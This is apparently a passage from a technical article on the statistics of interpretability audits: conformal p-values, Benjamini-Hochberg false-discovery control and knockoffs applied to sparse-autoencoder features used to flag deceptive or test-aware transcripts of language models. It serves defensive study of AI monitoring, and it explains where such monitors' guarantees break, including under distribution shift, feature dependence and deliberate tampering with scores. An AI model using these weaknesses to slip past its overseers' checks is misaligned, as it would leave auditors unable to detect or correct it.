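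Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE and left the language model intact. They fixed at random values either the feature directions or the patterns that activate them, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. An auditor who cites such scores as evidence for a feature should therefore also report the score of a partly random SAE on the same test.

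### What each comparison can show

| Comparison | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The architecture and the input are enough to produce the finding | Training contributed to it |
| Shuffled labels | The feature's activity is unrelated to the label, such as "deceptive" | The two go together in this data |
| Ordinary transcripts | This transcript comes from the same source as the ordinary ones | The transcript is unusual on this score |
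| Earlier checkpoint | The score behaves the same in both versions of the model | The model's internals or behaviour changed in between |

None of these results shows that something is dangerous. Shuffling tests whether a feature is associated with a label, but the association may come from some third property. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 would easily pass this test, even though it was only responding to the words "the keys". Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint can reveal any kind of change, but not a fault that the earlier version already had.

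Random networks are the right comparison for claims about what a model has learned, though they can take a lot of compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates the p-value by counting how many of B random networks do at least as well as the real one, adding one, and dividing by B + 1. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Running that many takes little compute for a probe, but much more for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each SAE, so 100 random repeats would take around 1,200 hours.

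To flag single transcripts, an auditor needs a calibration set of ordinary transcripts for comparison. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, describe three sources for such a set: simulation, earlier cases that experts supply, and part of the new data. All three have problems in an audit. Simulated tasks can make a model's features for being tested more active, so they are a poor comparison for flagging test awareness in real use. Real transcripts may contain undetected deception. A few deceptive transcripts in the calibration set raise the scores that a new transcript has to beat, which makes real problems harder to flag but doesn't add false flags.

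### The conformal p-value

The conformal p-value makes the comparison with ordinary transcripts exact. The auditor sets aside n ordinary transcripts that played no part in building the detector and scores them all. This is the calibration set. If larger scores are more suspicious, a new transcript with score S gets

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration transcripts, a new transcript that scores below exactly four of them gets a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005.

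The formula is valid if an ordinary new transcript is exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 transcripts is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to land at each of the 1,000 ranks. It lands in the top five with probability 5/1,000, so an ordinary transcript gets a p-value of 0.005 or less at most 0.5% of the time. The added 1 counts the new transcript itself and prevents a p-value of zero. Calibration scores that tie with the new score are counted as if they were higher, which raises the p-value.

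The p-values are valid even if the detector is useless, but such a detector will rarely give small p-values to the transcripts that matter. In one demonstration on space shuttle data, Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration cases and an FDR target of 20%. Their software caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an auditor usually has one set and may use it for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky set can make the p-values consistently too small. For example, suppose an auditor with 999 calibration transcripts flags everything with a p-value of 0.01 or less. The average false positive rate is 1%, but for 95% of calibration sets the actual rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious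 p-values that hold for the auditor's own set with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but an audit that uses them may miss more real problems.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent. If its scores happen to be low, every new transcript looks more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of two ordinary transcripts have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration transcripts. With 999 of them, the correlation is about 0.001. These small correlations add up when an auditor combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any problem. Fisher's test, a common method for this, assumes independence. With three times as many new transcripts as calibration transcripts, its nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes about 20%, and with ten times as many it becomes about 31%.

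Methods that select individual transcripts can be more robust to dependence between the p-values. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this dependence is positive, in the sense that a larger p-value for one ordinary transcript never makes large p-values for the others less likely. Under this kind of dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which the next section explains, still keeps the FDR at or below its target.

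### How many calibration transcripts an audit needs

With 999 calibration transcripts, no p-value can be lower than 0.001, however extreme the score. Suppose an audit tests 10,000 transcripts with an FDR target of 10%. Even if all of them are ordinary, about ten will score higher than the whole calibration set by chance and get a p-value of 0.001. If 50 transcripts get that p-value, about ten of them may be false flags, which is 20% and above the target. If 100 do, ten false flags are 10%, so the audit can keep all 100.

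The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applies the same arithmetic, so in this audit it keeps either no transcripts or at least 100. If 99 transcripts outscored every calibration case, they would not be enough on their own, even if all 99 contained real deception. The auditor would get an empty list and might take it as evidence that there was no deception.

Mary and Roquain give a rule for avoiding this. For m tests and an FDR target of α, the calibration set should have at least about

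n = m / (α × max(1, k))

members, where k is the number of real problems that the detector could pick out if it knew exactly how ordinary cases score. For 10,000 tests at 10%, this means 1,000 calibration transcripts if there are 100 such problems, 10,000 if there are ten, and 100,000 if there is only one. The rarest problems need the largest calibration sets. Software can score 100,000 transcripts, but people can't read them all to confirm that they are ordinary.

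The software from Hennhöfer and colleagues has an option that gets smaller p-values from the same data by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reading p-values off it. These p-values can be arbitrarily small, but the guarantee no longer holds, and the smallest ones depend on a guess about the curve's shape beyond the highest observed score. This matters most for an audit that flags only extreme cases, because it relies on those smallest p-values.

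### Percentile thresholds on many features

A 99th-percentile threshold is a rough conformal test that flags a transcript when its p-value is about 0.01 or less. Anthropic used such thresholds to monitor Mythos Preview during training. Such a threshold limits false flags for a single feature, but monitoring many features gives each transcript many chances to be flagged.

Suppose an audit watches 50 independent features, each with a threshold that 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed. An ordinary transcript stays below all 50 thresholds with probability 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61. The other 39% get at least one flag, which is more than 3,900 falsely flagged transcripts in a sample of 10,000. Real features overlap, so the actual share could be much lower. It would be 1% if all 50 features always rose and fell together, and it can't exceed 50% however the features are related.

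One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which works however the features are related. To keep the chance of any flag on an ordinary transcript at or below 1%, it sets each feature's p-value threshold at 0.0002. But a p-value that small requires at least 4,999 calibration transcripts.

The auditor can also give each transcript a single score. The auditor uses one set of ordinary transcripts to convert each feature's activation into a percentile, and takes the highest of a transcript's 50 percentiles as its score. A second set of ordinary transcripts is then used to calibrate that score in the usual way. The calibration transcripts are scored by the same rule, so the p-value already accounts for checking 50 features. It also accounts for any overlap between features, which the auditor doesn't have to measure. The test loses some sensitivity, because a transcript that is extreme on one important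 feature is compared with ordinary transcripts that are extreme on any of the 50.

### When the new transcripts are different

Conformal p-values fail when ordinary new transcripts no longer resemble the calibration set. Length alone can cause this when the score is the maximum activation in a transcript. Suppose each token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold by accident. A harmless chat of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of being flagged, and a harmless agent run of 10,000 tokens has nearly a 10% chance. If the calibration set contains mostly chats, the pipeline will flag agent runs for being long.

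The share of false flags can rise sharply. In the audit of 10,000 transcripts, a shift that made ordinary transcripts five times as likely to outscore the whole calibration set would produce about 50 false flags at the lowest p-value instead of ten. If 100 transcripts reached that p-value, about half of them would be false flags, although the audit was meant to keep the share to 10%.

If the auditor can observe what has changed, weights can correct for it. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each calibration case a weight w, which is the ratio of how common cases of its type are in the new data to how common they are in the calibration set. Leaving out their random tie-breaking, the p-value becomes

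p = (w_new + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least S) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration cases)

Suppose a calibration set has 900 chats and 100 agent runs, while new traffic is half chats and half agent runs. Each agent run then needs nine times the weight of a chat. If a new agent run scores below three calibration agent runs and above everything else, its p-value without weights is 4/1,001, about 0.004. With weights it is 36/1,809, about 0.02, because scores like this are more common in the new traffic than the calibration set suggests. Weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value for an agent run from about 0.001 to 0.005, so the auditor needs more calibration cases to get the same resolution.

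The method assumes that the auditor knows the weights, and that ordinary cases of the same type score the same way in both sets. It doesn't work if the calibration set contains no agent runs. Further training can also change what a feature responds to, even when the mix of tasks is the same. In that case the auditor needs a new calibration set from the new model.

Weights also disturb the positive dependence between p-values, so Jin and Candès could not prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the FDR, although it did in all their experiments. They developed a replacement, weighted conformalized selection, which uses an extra set of p-values to set each case's threshold and provably keeps the FDR at or below its target.

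Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, later settled the open question by proving that the ordinary procedure can exceed its target. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration cases, eight tests and a target of 10%, the FDR is about 11.4%. The example needs extreme weights, the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim also proves that, for m tests and a target of q, the worst relative excess is of order

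√(Bm / nq)

when this quantity is small, where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The same bound tells an auditor how far to lower the target to stay safe, but it demands a lot of data. For 100 tests at a 10% target, keeping the proven excess below 30% takes around 38,000 calibration cases for each unit of B. With the weights from the agent-run example, that is about 340,000.

The worst cases that Lim found by computer search were much milder than the proven bound, and none exceeded the target by more than about half. Most of the excess also arises in a related task, selecting cases by a predicted outcome. In outlier detection, which is closer to flagging transcripts, the main source of excess disappears in Lim's limiting model when B is small enough compared with n. An auditor who needs a guarantee can use weighted conformalized selection. For other auditors, errors in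 the weights are probably the larger risk, since both papers assume the weights are known.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

A p-value also loses its meaning if the auditor uses the same data to choose a feature and to test it. Suppose an auditor compares 32,768 features on a set of deceptive and honest transcripts, picks the one that separates them best and reports its p-value from those transcripts. Even if every feature is pure noise, the smallest of 32,768 independent p-values will typically be around 0.00003. Brain imaging researchers call this the non-independence error, and Bennett and colleagues distinguish it from the failure to correct for many tests. If a voxel is selected partly because noise inflated its measured effect, the effect will still be inflated when the researcher measures it again in the same data.

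Splitting the data avoids this. The auditor searches one half freely, writes down a short list of features and tests only those on the other half. The auditor still has to correct for multiple tests, but for perhaps 20 features instead of 32,768. Each half has fewer real cases, though, which matters most when examples of deception are scarce. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview included features that researchers had noticed in earlier investigations. This is a problem only if the test cases include transcripts from those investigations.

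Reuse can also be harder to notice. A detector trained on the calibration transcripts may give them unusually low scores, which makes new ordinary transcripts look suspicious by comparison. An auditor who reads the first flags, adjusts the detector and reruns it on the same transcripts has let the test data influence the score.

Filtering transcripts before the test causes a similar mismatch. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.1, for example, began with transcripts that a behavioural monitor had flagged. Such transcripts may score higher than average on many features even when they are harmless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the p-value remains valid if the auditor applies the same filter to the calibration set and keeps only the cases that pass, as long as the filter doesn't depend on the order of the cases. If the monitor passes 2% of ordinary transcripts, a calibration set of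 50,000 shrinks to 1,000, and the smallest possible p-value rises back to about 0.001.

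## Choosing a cutoff that limits the share of false flags

An audit can produce thousands of p-values, and the auditor has to decide which are small enough to keep. A fixed cutoff doesn't limit the share of false flags, because it allows about the same number of false flags whether the audit also finds ten real problems or a thousand. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure sets the cutoff based on the p-values and loosens it when many are small. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed both the procedure and the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*.

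### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

For m p-values and an FDR target of q, the auditor does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Keep the first k flags. If no rank qualifies, keep none.

Suppose the auditor tests m items and keeps every item with a p-value of at most t. Each ordinary item passes with probability t, so the auditor should expect at most about mt false flags. If R items pass, the share of false flags is at most about mt/R. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure uses the largest t for which this estimate is no higher than the chosen limit q.

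That estimate is not yet a proof, because the cutoff depends on the data. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, give an argument that completes the proof for independent p-values. They hold every p-value fixed except that of one ordinary item. The fixed p-values determine k, the number of flags BH will keep if it keeps this item. The item passes with probability kq/m and adds 1/k to the false share when it does, so it adds q/m on average. With m₀ ordinary items, the FDR is m₀q/m, which is never more than q.

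This example uses ten features, a target of q = 0.05, and the p-values 0.0002, 0.003, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.041, 0.09, 0.27, 0.55 and 0.81. The table gives only the first six, since the other four exceed every threshold.

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0034 |
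| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0102 |

BH keeps five features. Bonferroni keeps two, as does Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter form of BH for p-values that depend on each other in unknown ways. BH keeps every feature up to the last rank whose p-value meets its threshold. If the fourth p-value were 0.0205, it would miss its own threshold of 0.020, but BH would still keep it because the fifth qualifies.

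Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes, such as bleeding and death. The investigators claimed lower mortality based on a p-value of 0.0095, without correcting for the other 14 comparisons. That result misses Bonferroni's 5% threshold of 0.0033 but passes under BH, because 0.0095 is the fourth smallest p-value and the threshold at rank four is 0.0133.

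BH's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of features flagged. With 32,768 features and a target of 10%, the only feature flagged would need a p-value of about 0.000003, the same as under Bonferroni. If BH flags 300 features, the cutoff rises to about 0.0009. A feature can therefore pass because other features have strong evidence, which is reasonable as long as those features are separate findings.

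### When features depend on each other

SAE features overlap, split one concept between them and are often active together, so their p-values are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still keeps the FDR at or below q under positive regression dependence. This means that for every ordinary feature i, and any condition D that stays true when scores go up, the probability P(X in D | Xᵢ = x) never falls as x rises, where X is the list of all scores. Conformal p-values from a shared calibration set have this property.

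For normally distributed scores and one-sided tests, the condition holds if no ordinary feature is negatively correlated with any other feature in the audit. The real problems can be correlated with each other in any way.

It is unclear whether SAE features meet this condition. When a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one, the broad feature tends to be inactive when the narrow one is active, which can make the two negatively correlated. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, tested 12,005 SAE features for differences between two groups of survey answers and declined to assume positive dependence because the statistics could depend on each other in complicated ways.

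An auditor who wants features that are either more or less active than usual needs two-sided tests, and in these tests positive correlations between the scores no longer guarantee positive dependence between the p-values. With two-sided tests, BH can exceed its target FDR even for correlated normal scores. Dobriban (2026) showed this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, using a proof found by GPT-5.6 Pro and an example whose FDR is above 1.04% at a target of 1%. For about twenty years, most statisticians who worked on the question had believed that BH controlled the FDR for normal scores with any correlations.

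That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) reports larger ones. At a target of 5%, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. At a target of 10%, the figures are 12.1% and 15.2%. The ratio of the worst-case FDR to the target grows very slowly but without limit as the target shrinks. These are specially built cases, and the one-sided example needs ordinary features that rise together while the truly anomalous ones fall.

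Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version that works under any dependence. The auditor runs BH with q divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 32,768 features this sum is about 11, so an auditor who wants a guaranteed 10% limit has to run BH at 0.9%. Bonferroni is then often the better choice. It also holds under any dependence, it limits the chance of even one false flag, and its cutoff at the same 10% level is looser unless the Benjamini-Yekutieli version of BH can keep at least 11 features. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is therefore worth using only when the auditor expects a fairly long list. A variant of BH for e-values, another measure of evidence, also allows any dependence.

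Benjamini and Yekutieli call the kind of distribution that requires the full correction "quite bizarre", and Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, note that BH rarely performs that badly in practice. They prove that for normal scores the factor of 11 need not keep growing with the number of tests, provided that correlations fade with distance along the list. This result helps little with SAE features, because they have no natural order. The bound is also loose, since at a 10% target with nearly all features ordinary, the factor they calculate is still almost 10.

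For flags that only go into a queue for further tests, ordinary BH seems a reasonable choice, since its known failures are modest and later tests can catch the extra false flags. An auditor who publishes the FDR as a guarantee has a stronger reason to accept the stricter cutoff of Benjamini-Yekutieli. Carlson instead used resampling to estimate how the statistics vary together. This method limits the chance of k or more false flags, for a small k that the researcher picks. Its guarantee is approximate because it relies on large samples.

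### When one problem produces many flags

Carlson's results also show that counting features can exaggerate the number of findings. Carlson analyzed 1,033 answers to a question about why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Half of the respondents had learned that this person joined after reading an article. Carlson limited the chance of five or more false flags to 5% and got 11 features. Seven of the 11 descriptions mention articles, including "mentions of an article" and "article or report content", so although all 11 features may be real, they amount to far fewer than 11 findings.

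With BH, such copies also let in unrelated false flags. Suppose an audit tests 32,768 features at a target of 10%, and the model has one real problem, which appears as 40 near-identical features with very small p-values. BH keeps all 40, which makes its cutoff at least 40 times as loose as it would be for a single feature, so on average about four ordinary features pass too. Four false flags out of 44 is about 9%, so the list meets its target. But a reviewer who merges the copies has five leads, and four of them are false. If the same problem had appeared as a single feature, BH would usually have added no false flags.

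An FDR over features therefore can't be used as an FDR over problems. Geneticists faced the same difficulty because neighbouring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so one cause can make dozens of them significant. Brzyski, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling the Rate of GWAS False Discoveries*, conclude that FDR methods work satisfactorily only if each rejected hypothesis corresponds to one distinct discovery. For SAEs, the number of features per problem also depends on the dictionary. If a larger dictionary splits the same problem into more features, BH will admit more unrelated flags at the same target FDR, even though the model hasn't changed.

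Deleting the copies afterwards doesn't restore the guarantee. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give a toy example in which removing redundant discoveries doubles the false share from one sixth to one third. In the audit above, merging the copies raises the false share from 9% to 80%.

### Testing groups of features

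One remedy is to test groups of features instead of individual features. The auditor groups the features before looking at the outcome, for instance by how similar their directions are or how often they are active together on ordinary text. The auditor then computes one p-value per group and applies BH to those p-values. Brzyski and colleagues used this approach for DNA variants. A problem with 40 copies then counts as one finding and loosens the cutoff only as much as one finding should.

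A common way to get a group's p-value is the Simes test. For a group of n features with sorted p-values p₁ to pₙ, it takes the smallest value of

n × pⱼ / j

over all ranks j. If 40 copies all have a p-value of 0.00001, the result is 0.00001, so the group pays no penalty for its size. Multiplying the smallest p-value by 40, as Bonferroni would, gives 0.0004. With 4,000 groups and a 10% target, a lone group needs 0.000025, so it passes with Simes and fails with Bonferroni. The Simes test relies on independence or positive dependence within the group.

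The null hypothesis for a group is that none of its features is related to the behaviour, so rejecting it shows only that at least one of them is. Brain imaging researchers often forget this. *Cluster extent inference revisited* (2022) warns against assuming that most voxels in a large significant cluster are active, because the test shows only that at least one is. In an audit, a significant group of 200 features could contain only one that is related to the behaviour. Smaller groups are more informative, but if they are too small, copies of one problem end up in several groups.

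Controlling the FDR takes more care when the groups being tested are formed from the results, because the standard FDR assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) describes a neuroscientist who marks every connected region with activity above some level and tests each region, which makes the number of tests random. An auditor who clusters only the features that happened to score high has the same problem.

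An auditor who prefers to test single features and merge them later can use Focused BH, proposed by Katsevich and colleagues. It differs from ordinary BH only in how it estimates the false share. For each cutoff t, it divides mt by the number of features that would remain after merging, rather than the number that pass. With 40 copies of one problem, one feature remains, and the cutoff stays at about 0.000003.

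The auditor must fix the merging rule before the test. Under positive dependence, the rule must also be monotonic, meaning smaller p-values or a longer list of features can never leave fewer items after merging. Keeping the strongest feature from each fixed group meets this condition. A clustering program that runs on the flags may not, because one new flag can join two clusters. Focused BH can also be too strict, since mt still counts every copy as a separate chance of a false flag.

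Grouping by topic and running BH separately on each topic, as Guo and colleagues did with their tasks, is a different procedure, and it may not limit the share of false flags in the combined list. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that the separate limits carry over to the combined list if every family of tests is large and none consists entirely of true null hypotheses. In a safety audit, most families may consist entirely of true nulls. Suppose an auditor runs BH at 10% for each of 50 concepts and only two of them involve a real problem. Each of the other 48 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one false flag, so about five will. If both real problems are also flagged, about five of the seven flagged concepts are false alarms.

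Running BH once on all the tests avoids this, and may not lose many findings. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a disputed study of lead exposure in children, which had compared 35 outcomes grouped into three families. Critics had wanted a single correction for all 35. Under a family-wise limit of 5%, a single correction reduces the number of significant outcomes from six to two. Under BH, nine outcomes are significant whether the families are corrected together or separately.

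### Giving some features more of the error budget

Ordinary BH treats every feature alike, even if an auditor has good reason to suspect some more than others. In weighted BH, the auditor gives each feature a weight before seeing any p-values, and the weights must average 1. The auditor then divides each p-value by its weight and runs BH as usual.

For independent p-values, the proof is almost the same as before, except that an ordinary feature with weight w adds wq/m to the FDR instead of q/m. The weights sum to m, so the FDR can't exceed q.

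Suppose an auditor picks 300 of 32,768 features in advance because they seem related to deception, and gives each a weight of 50. The remaining features then get a weight of about 0.55. At any given rank, the p-value cutoff is 50 times the ordinary BH cutoff for features on the list and a little over half the ordinary cutoff for the rest. If the list is a poor guess, the audit loses some ability to find real problems, but the FDR limit still holds. Clinical trials use a cruder form of this idea when researchers name a few primary outcomes beforehand and treat the rest as secondary.

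An auditor may also raise a weight because a problem would be grave, whether or not it is likely. The limit of q applies to the whole list, and features with high weights pass on weaker evidence, so the false share among the gravest flags can be well above q. That may be acceptable for a fault that could cause serious harm, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that 90% of the deception flags are real because the audit had a 10% target. If an auditor raises a feature's weight after seeing that its p-value is small, the guarantee no longer holds.

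### A probability for each flag

The FDR describes a list, but a reviewer with one flag wants to know how likely that flag is to be false. The local false discovery rate answers this question. It assumes that every score comes from one of two groups, ordinary items or real problems. If π₀ is the share of ordinary items, f₀(s) is how common score s is among ordinary items, and f(s) is how common it is among all items, then

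local FDR at s = π₀f₀(s) / f(s)

Flags on the same list can have very different chances of being false. Suppose that 1% of features are real problems, that ordinary features have standard normal scores, and that real problems have normal scores with the same spread but an average of 4. Keeping every feature that scores above 3.12 gives a list with an FDR of about 10%. On that list, a flag with a score of 4 has a 3% chance of being false, while a flag just above the cutoff has a 53% chance.

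The local FDR also lets an auditor weigh mistakes by how serious they are. Statisticians often judge a procedure by a total loss with separate penalties for false flags and misses, as *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality Under Sparsity of the Gavrilov-Benjamini-Sarkar Step-Down Testing Procedure* (2026) does. If the penalty for a miss is c times the penalty for a false flag, the auditor minimises the expected loss by keeping every flag with a local FDR below c/(1 + c). For c = 9, the auditor keeps every flag with less than a 90% chance of being false.

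Nobody knows π₀ or f in advance, so the auditor has to estimate them. The simplest way is to count the features in a narrow band of scores. If chance alone would put ten features there and the audit finds 40, a flag in that band has about a 25% chance of being false. The estimate becomes very rough when there are few features to count, and there may be only two or three at the extreme scores that matter most. Copies of a feature also distort the estimate, because 40 versions of one feature can fill a band and make an unrelated flag in that band seem far more credible than it is.

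### Why one audit can do much worse than its target

Because the FDR is an average, the false share in a single audit can be much higher. If a model has no real problems and the tests are independent, BH with a 10% target keeps nothing in 90% of audits. In the other 10%, it keeps at least one flag, and every flag it keeps is false. The false share averages 10% across all audits, but it is 100% in every audit that keeps any flags. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no method that ever keeps a flag can limit the false share in every run, or even on average among the runs with flags, because all the null hypotheses might be true. A model with no real problems is a realistic case for a safety audit, where such problems may be very rare.

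Dependence makes results vary more from one audit to the next. If an ordinary feature has 40 near-copies, then by chance either none of them pass the cutoff or nearly all do. According to Shang and Guo, dependence mainly affects this variability, not the average. In Dobriban's example, all the scores share one hidden factor, and the target share of false flags is 1%. The bounds in the proof imply that when this factor is more than three standard deviations above its mean, which happens in about one audit in 740, at least 39% of the flags are false on average.

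*Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016) reports a similar gap in real data on how symptoms relate to the location of brain damage. At an FDR of 1.8%, 1,703 voxels passed, which suggests about 30 were false. After shuffling the data to see what chance could produce, the researchers concluded that more than 100 might be false, and took this as evidence that the FDR method gives incorrect results. But 30 is an average, while the shuffling appears to set an upper limit for a bad run, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation.

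The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the scores. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that deliberately altering a few scores, sometimes just one, can void the guarantee.

A low FDR doesn't show that an audit found most of the problems. An audit that keeps no flags has a false share of zero, even if the model has a dozen hidden faults. In the example with ten features, BH dropped the one with a p-value of 0.041. That feature may well have been a real problem, and the calculation doesn't estimate how likely that is. Lowering the target from 10% to 1% reduces the expected share of false flags, but it can only increase the number of real problems the audit misses.

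## Knockoffs: comparing features with synthetic copies

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a valid p-value for every feature, and auditors usually get one by testing each feature separately against the outcome. Such a test can't distinguish a feature that carries information about the outcome from one that is merely active alongside it. In film reviews, a feature for exclamation marks might correlate with praise only because a feature for the word "wonderful" is often active in the same sentences. A single regression on all the features would separate the two, but p-values from large regressions can be badly wrong. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regressions with 500 cases and 200 variables. Variables with no effect got p-values below 0.001 about 15 to 23 times as often as they should have.

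Knockoffs control false discoveries without p-values. For each feature, the auditor makes a synthetic copy that keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A model then predicts the outcome from the originals and the copies together. A copy can get more weight than its original only by luck, so the number of copies that do indicates how many originals came out ahead by luck. Barber and Candès (2015) introduced the method in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, for linear regression with more observations than variables. Candès and colleagues extended it to any kind of outcome and any number of variables, and called their version Model-X knockoffs. On data from a genetic study of Crohn's disease, it made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

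### How the copies work

The null hypothesis for a feature is that it tells nothing more about the outcome once the model has all the other features. The copies have to meet two conditions. The auditor must make them without looking at the outcome, and they must satisfy the swap condition. If X is the list of features and X̃ the list of copies, then for any set S of features,

(X, X̃) with the members of S and their copies exchanged has the same distribution as (X, X̃)

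Shuffling a feature's values doesn't achieve this. A shuffled exclamation-mark feature would lose its correlation with "wonderful", so the original would tend to score higher even if it added nothing to the prediction. A proper copy keeps that correlation, so a null original has no advantage over it.

For normally distributed features with covariance matrix Σ, the auditor can draw copies that have covariance Σ among themselves and Σ − diag(s) with the originals. Larger numbers in s make each copy less similar to its original, which makes it easier for a real feature to beat its copy.

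The auditor then fits one regression to the originals and copies. If bⱼ is the weight of feature j and b̃ⱼ the weight of its copy, a common score is

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

A positive W means that the original got more weight. Candès and colleagues prove that, whatever the sizes of the scores, the signs of the null features' scores behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Null features should therefore score above t about as often as they score below −t. The knockoff+ rule picks the smallest t for which

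(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps every feature with W ≥ t. If 60 originals and five copies win by at least t, the ratio is 6/60, or 10%. With valid copies, the rule keeps the FDR at or below q for any sample size.

The added 1 makes a large difference to short lists. Suppose no feature is real and the auditor leaves out the 1. Half the time, the score furthest from zero is positive, so the ratio at that score is 0/1, which meets any target. At least half of such audits would therefore report a false flag.

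If two SAE features are always active together and to the same degree, neither adds information about the outcome beyond the other. Both therefore count as null, even if each predicts the outcome perfectly. Knockoffs may discard all 40 near-copies of a single problem, which BH would keep. An auditor can reduce this risk by merging near-duplicate features before making the synthetic copies.

### The sentiment experiment

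Enkhbayar applied Model-X knockoffs to SAE features, and describes this as the method's first use in interpretability. The features came from an existing 32,768-feature SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Estimating how the features vary together takes more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. He drew one set of Gaussian copies and fitted a logistic regression to the 512 features and their 512 copies.

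The scores ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. At a target FDR of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The knockoff+ formula implies that at most 11 copies beat their originals by 0.158 or more. The top-ranked feature was active on 74% of the sentences and the third-ranked on 5%. The average score of the features kept was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, although selecting features by score makes some gap inevitable.

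Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a real feature with a weak signal can miss the cutoff. In the paper, 332 features beat their synthetic copies (W was positive) and 180 lost or tied. If null features win as often as they lose, at most about 180 of the 332 wins are due to luck, and the other 150 or so, give or take 40, are due to real signal. If 10% of the 129 selected features are false, about 116 are real, so a few dozen real features probably missed the cutoff. The true number could be higher, since real features can also lose to their copies.

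The copies may also have made the test insensitive. Enkhbayar used a construction that gives every feature the same s, which can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is close to zero whenever some combination of features hardly varies. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features, this construction makes originals and copies nearly indistinguishable and leaves the test with very little power.

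A truly null feature adds nothing to a prediction of sentiment from the other 511 features, but it may matter for another task, so it isn't noise in the ordinary sense. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading patterns. Under the method, about half of all null features should score below zero, so a few strongly negative scores need no special explanation.

### Gaussian copies of features that are mostly zero

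The 10% guarantee requires copies drawn from the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar says in the abstract that the copies rely on a Gaussian stand-in, but says in the list of contributions that the method does not assume normality. SAE activations are far from Gaussian because they are never negative and many are zero on most text. A feature that is active on 5% of sentences is exactly zero on the other 95%, while its Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The swap condition fails because the two are easy to tell apart.

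Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, calculate how much harm a wrong distribution can do. For each null feature they define a number that measures how well the data distinguish the original from its copy. For any ε of zero or more, the FDR is at most

q × e^ε + the probability that this number exceeds ε for some null feature

If the number never exceeds 0.7, a 10% target becomes a limit of about 20%. But the result assumes that the true and fitted distributions allow the same values. If only one of them produces exact zeros, the number can be infinite, and the bound is then uninformative.

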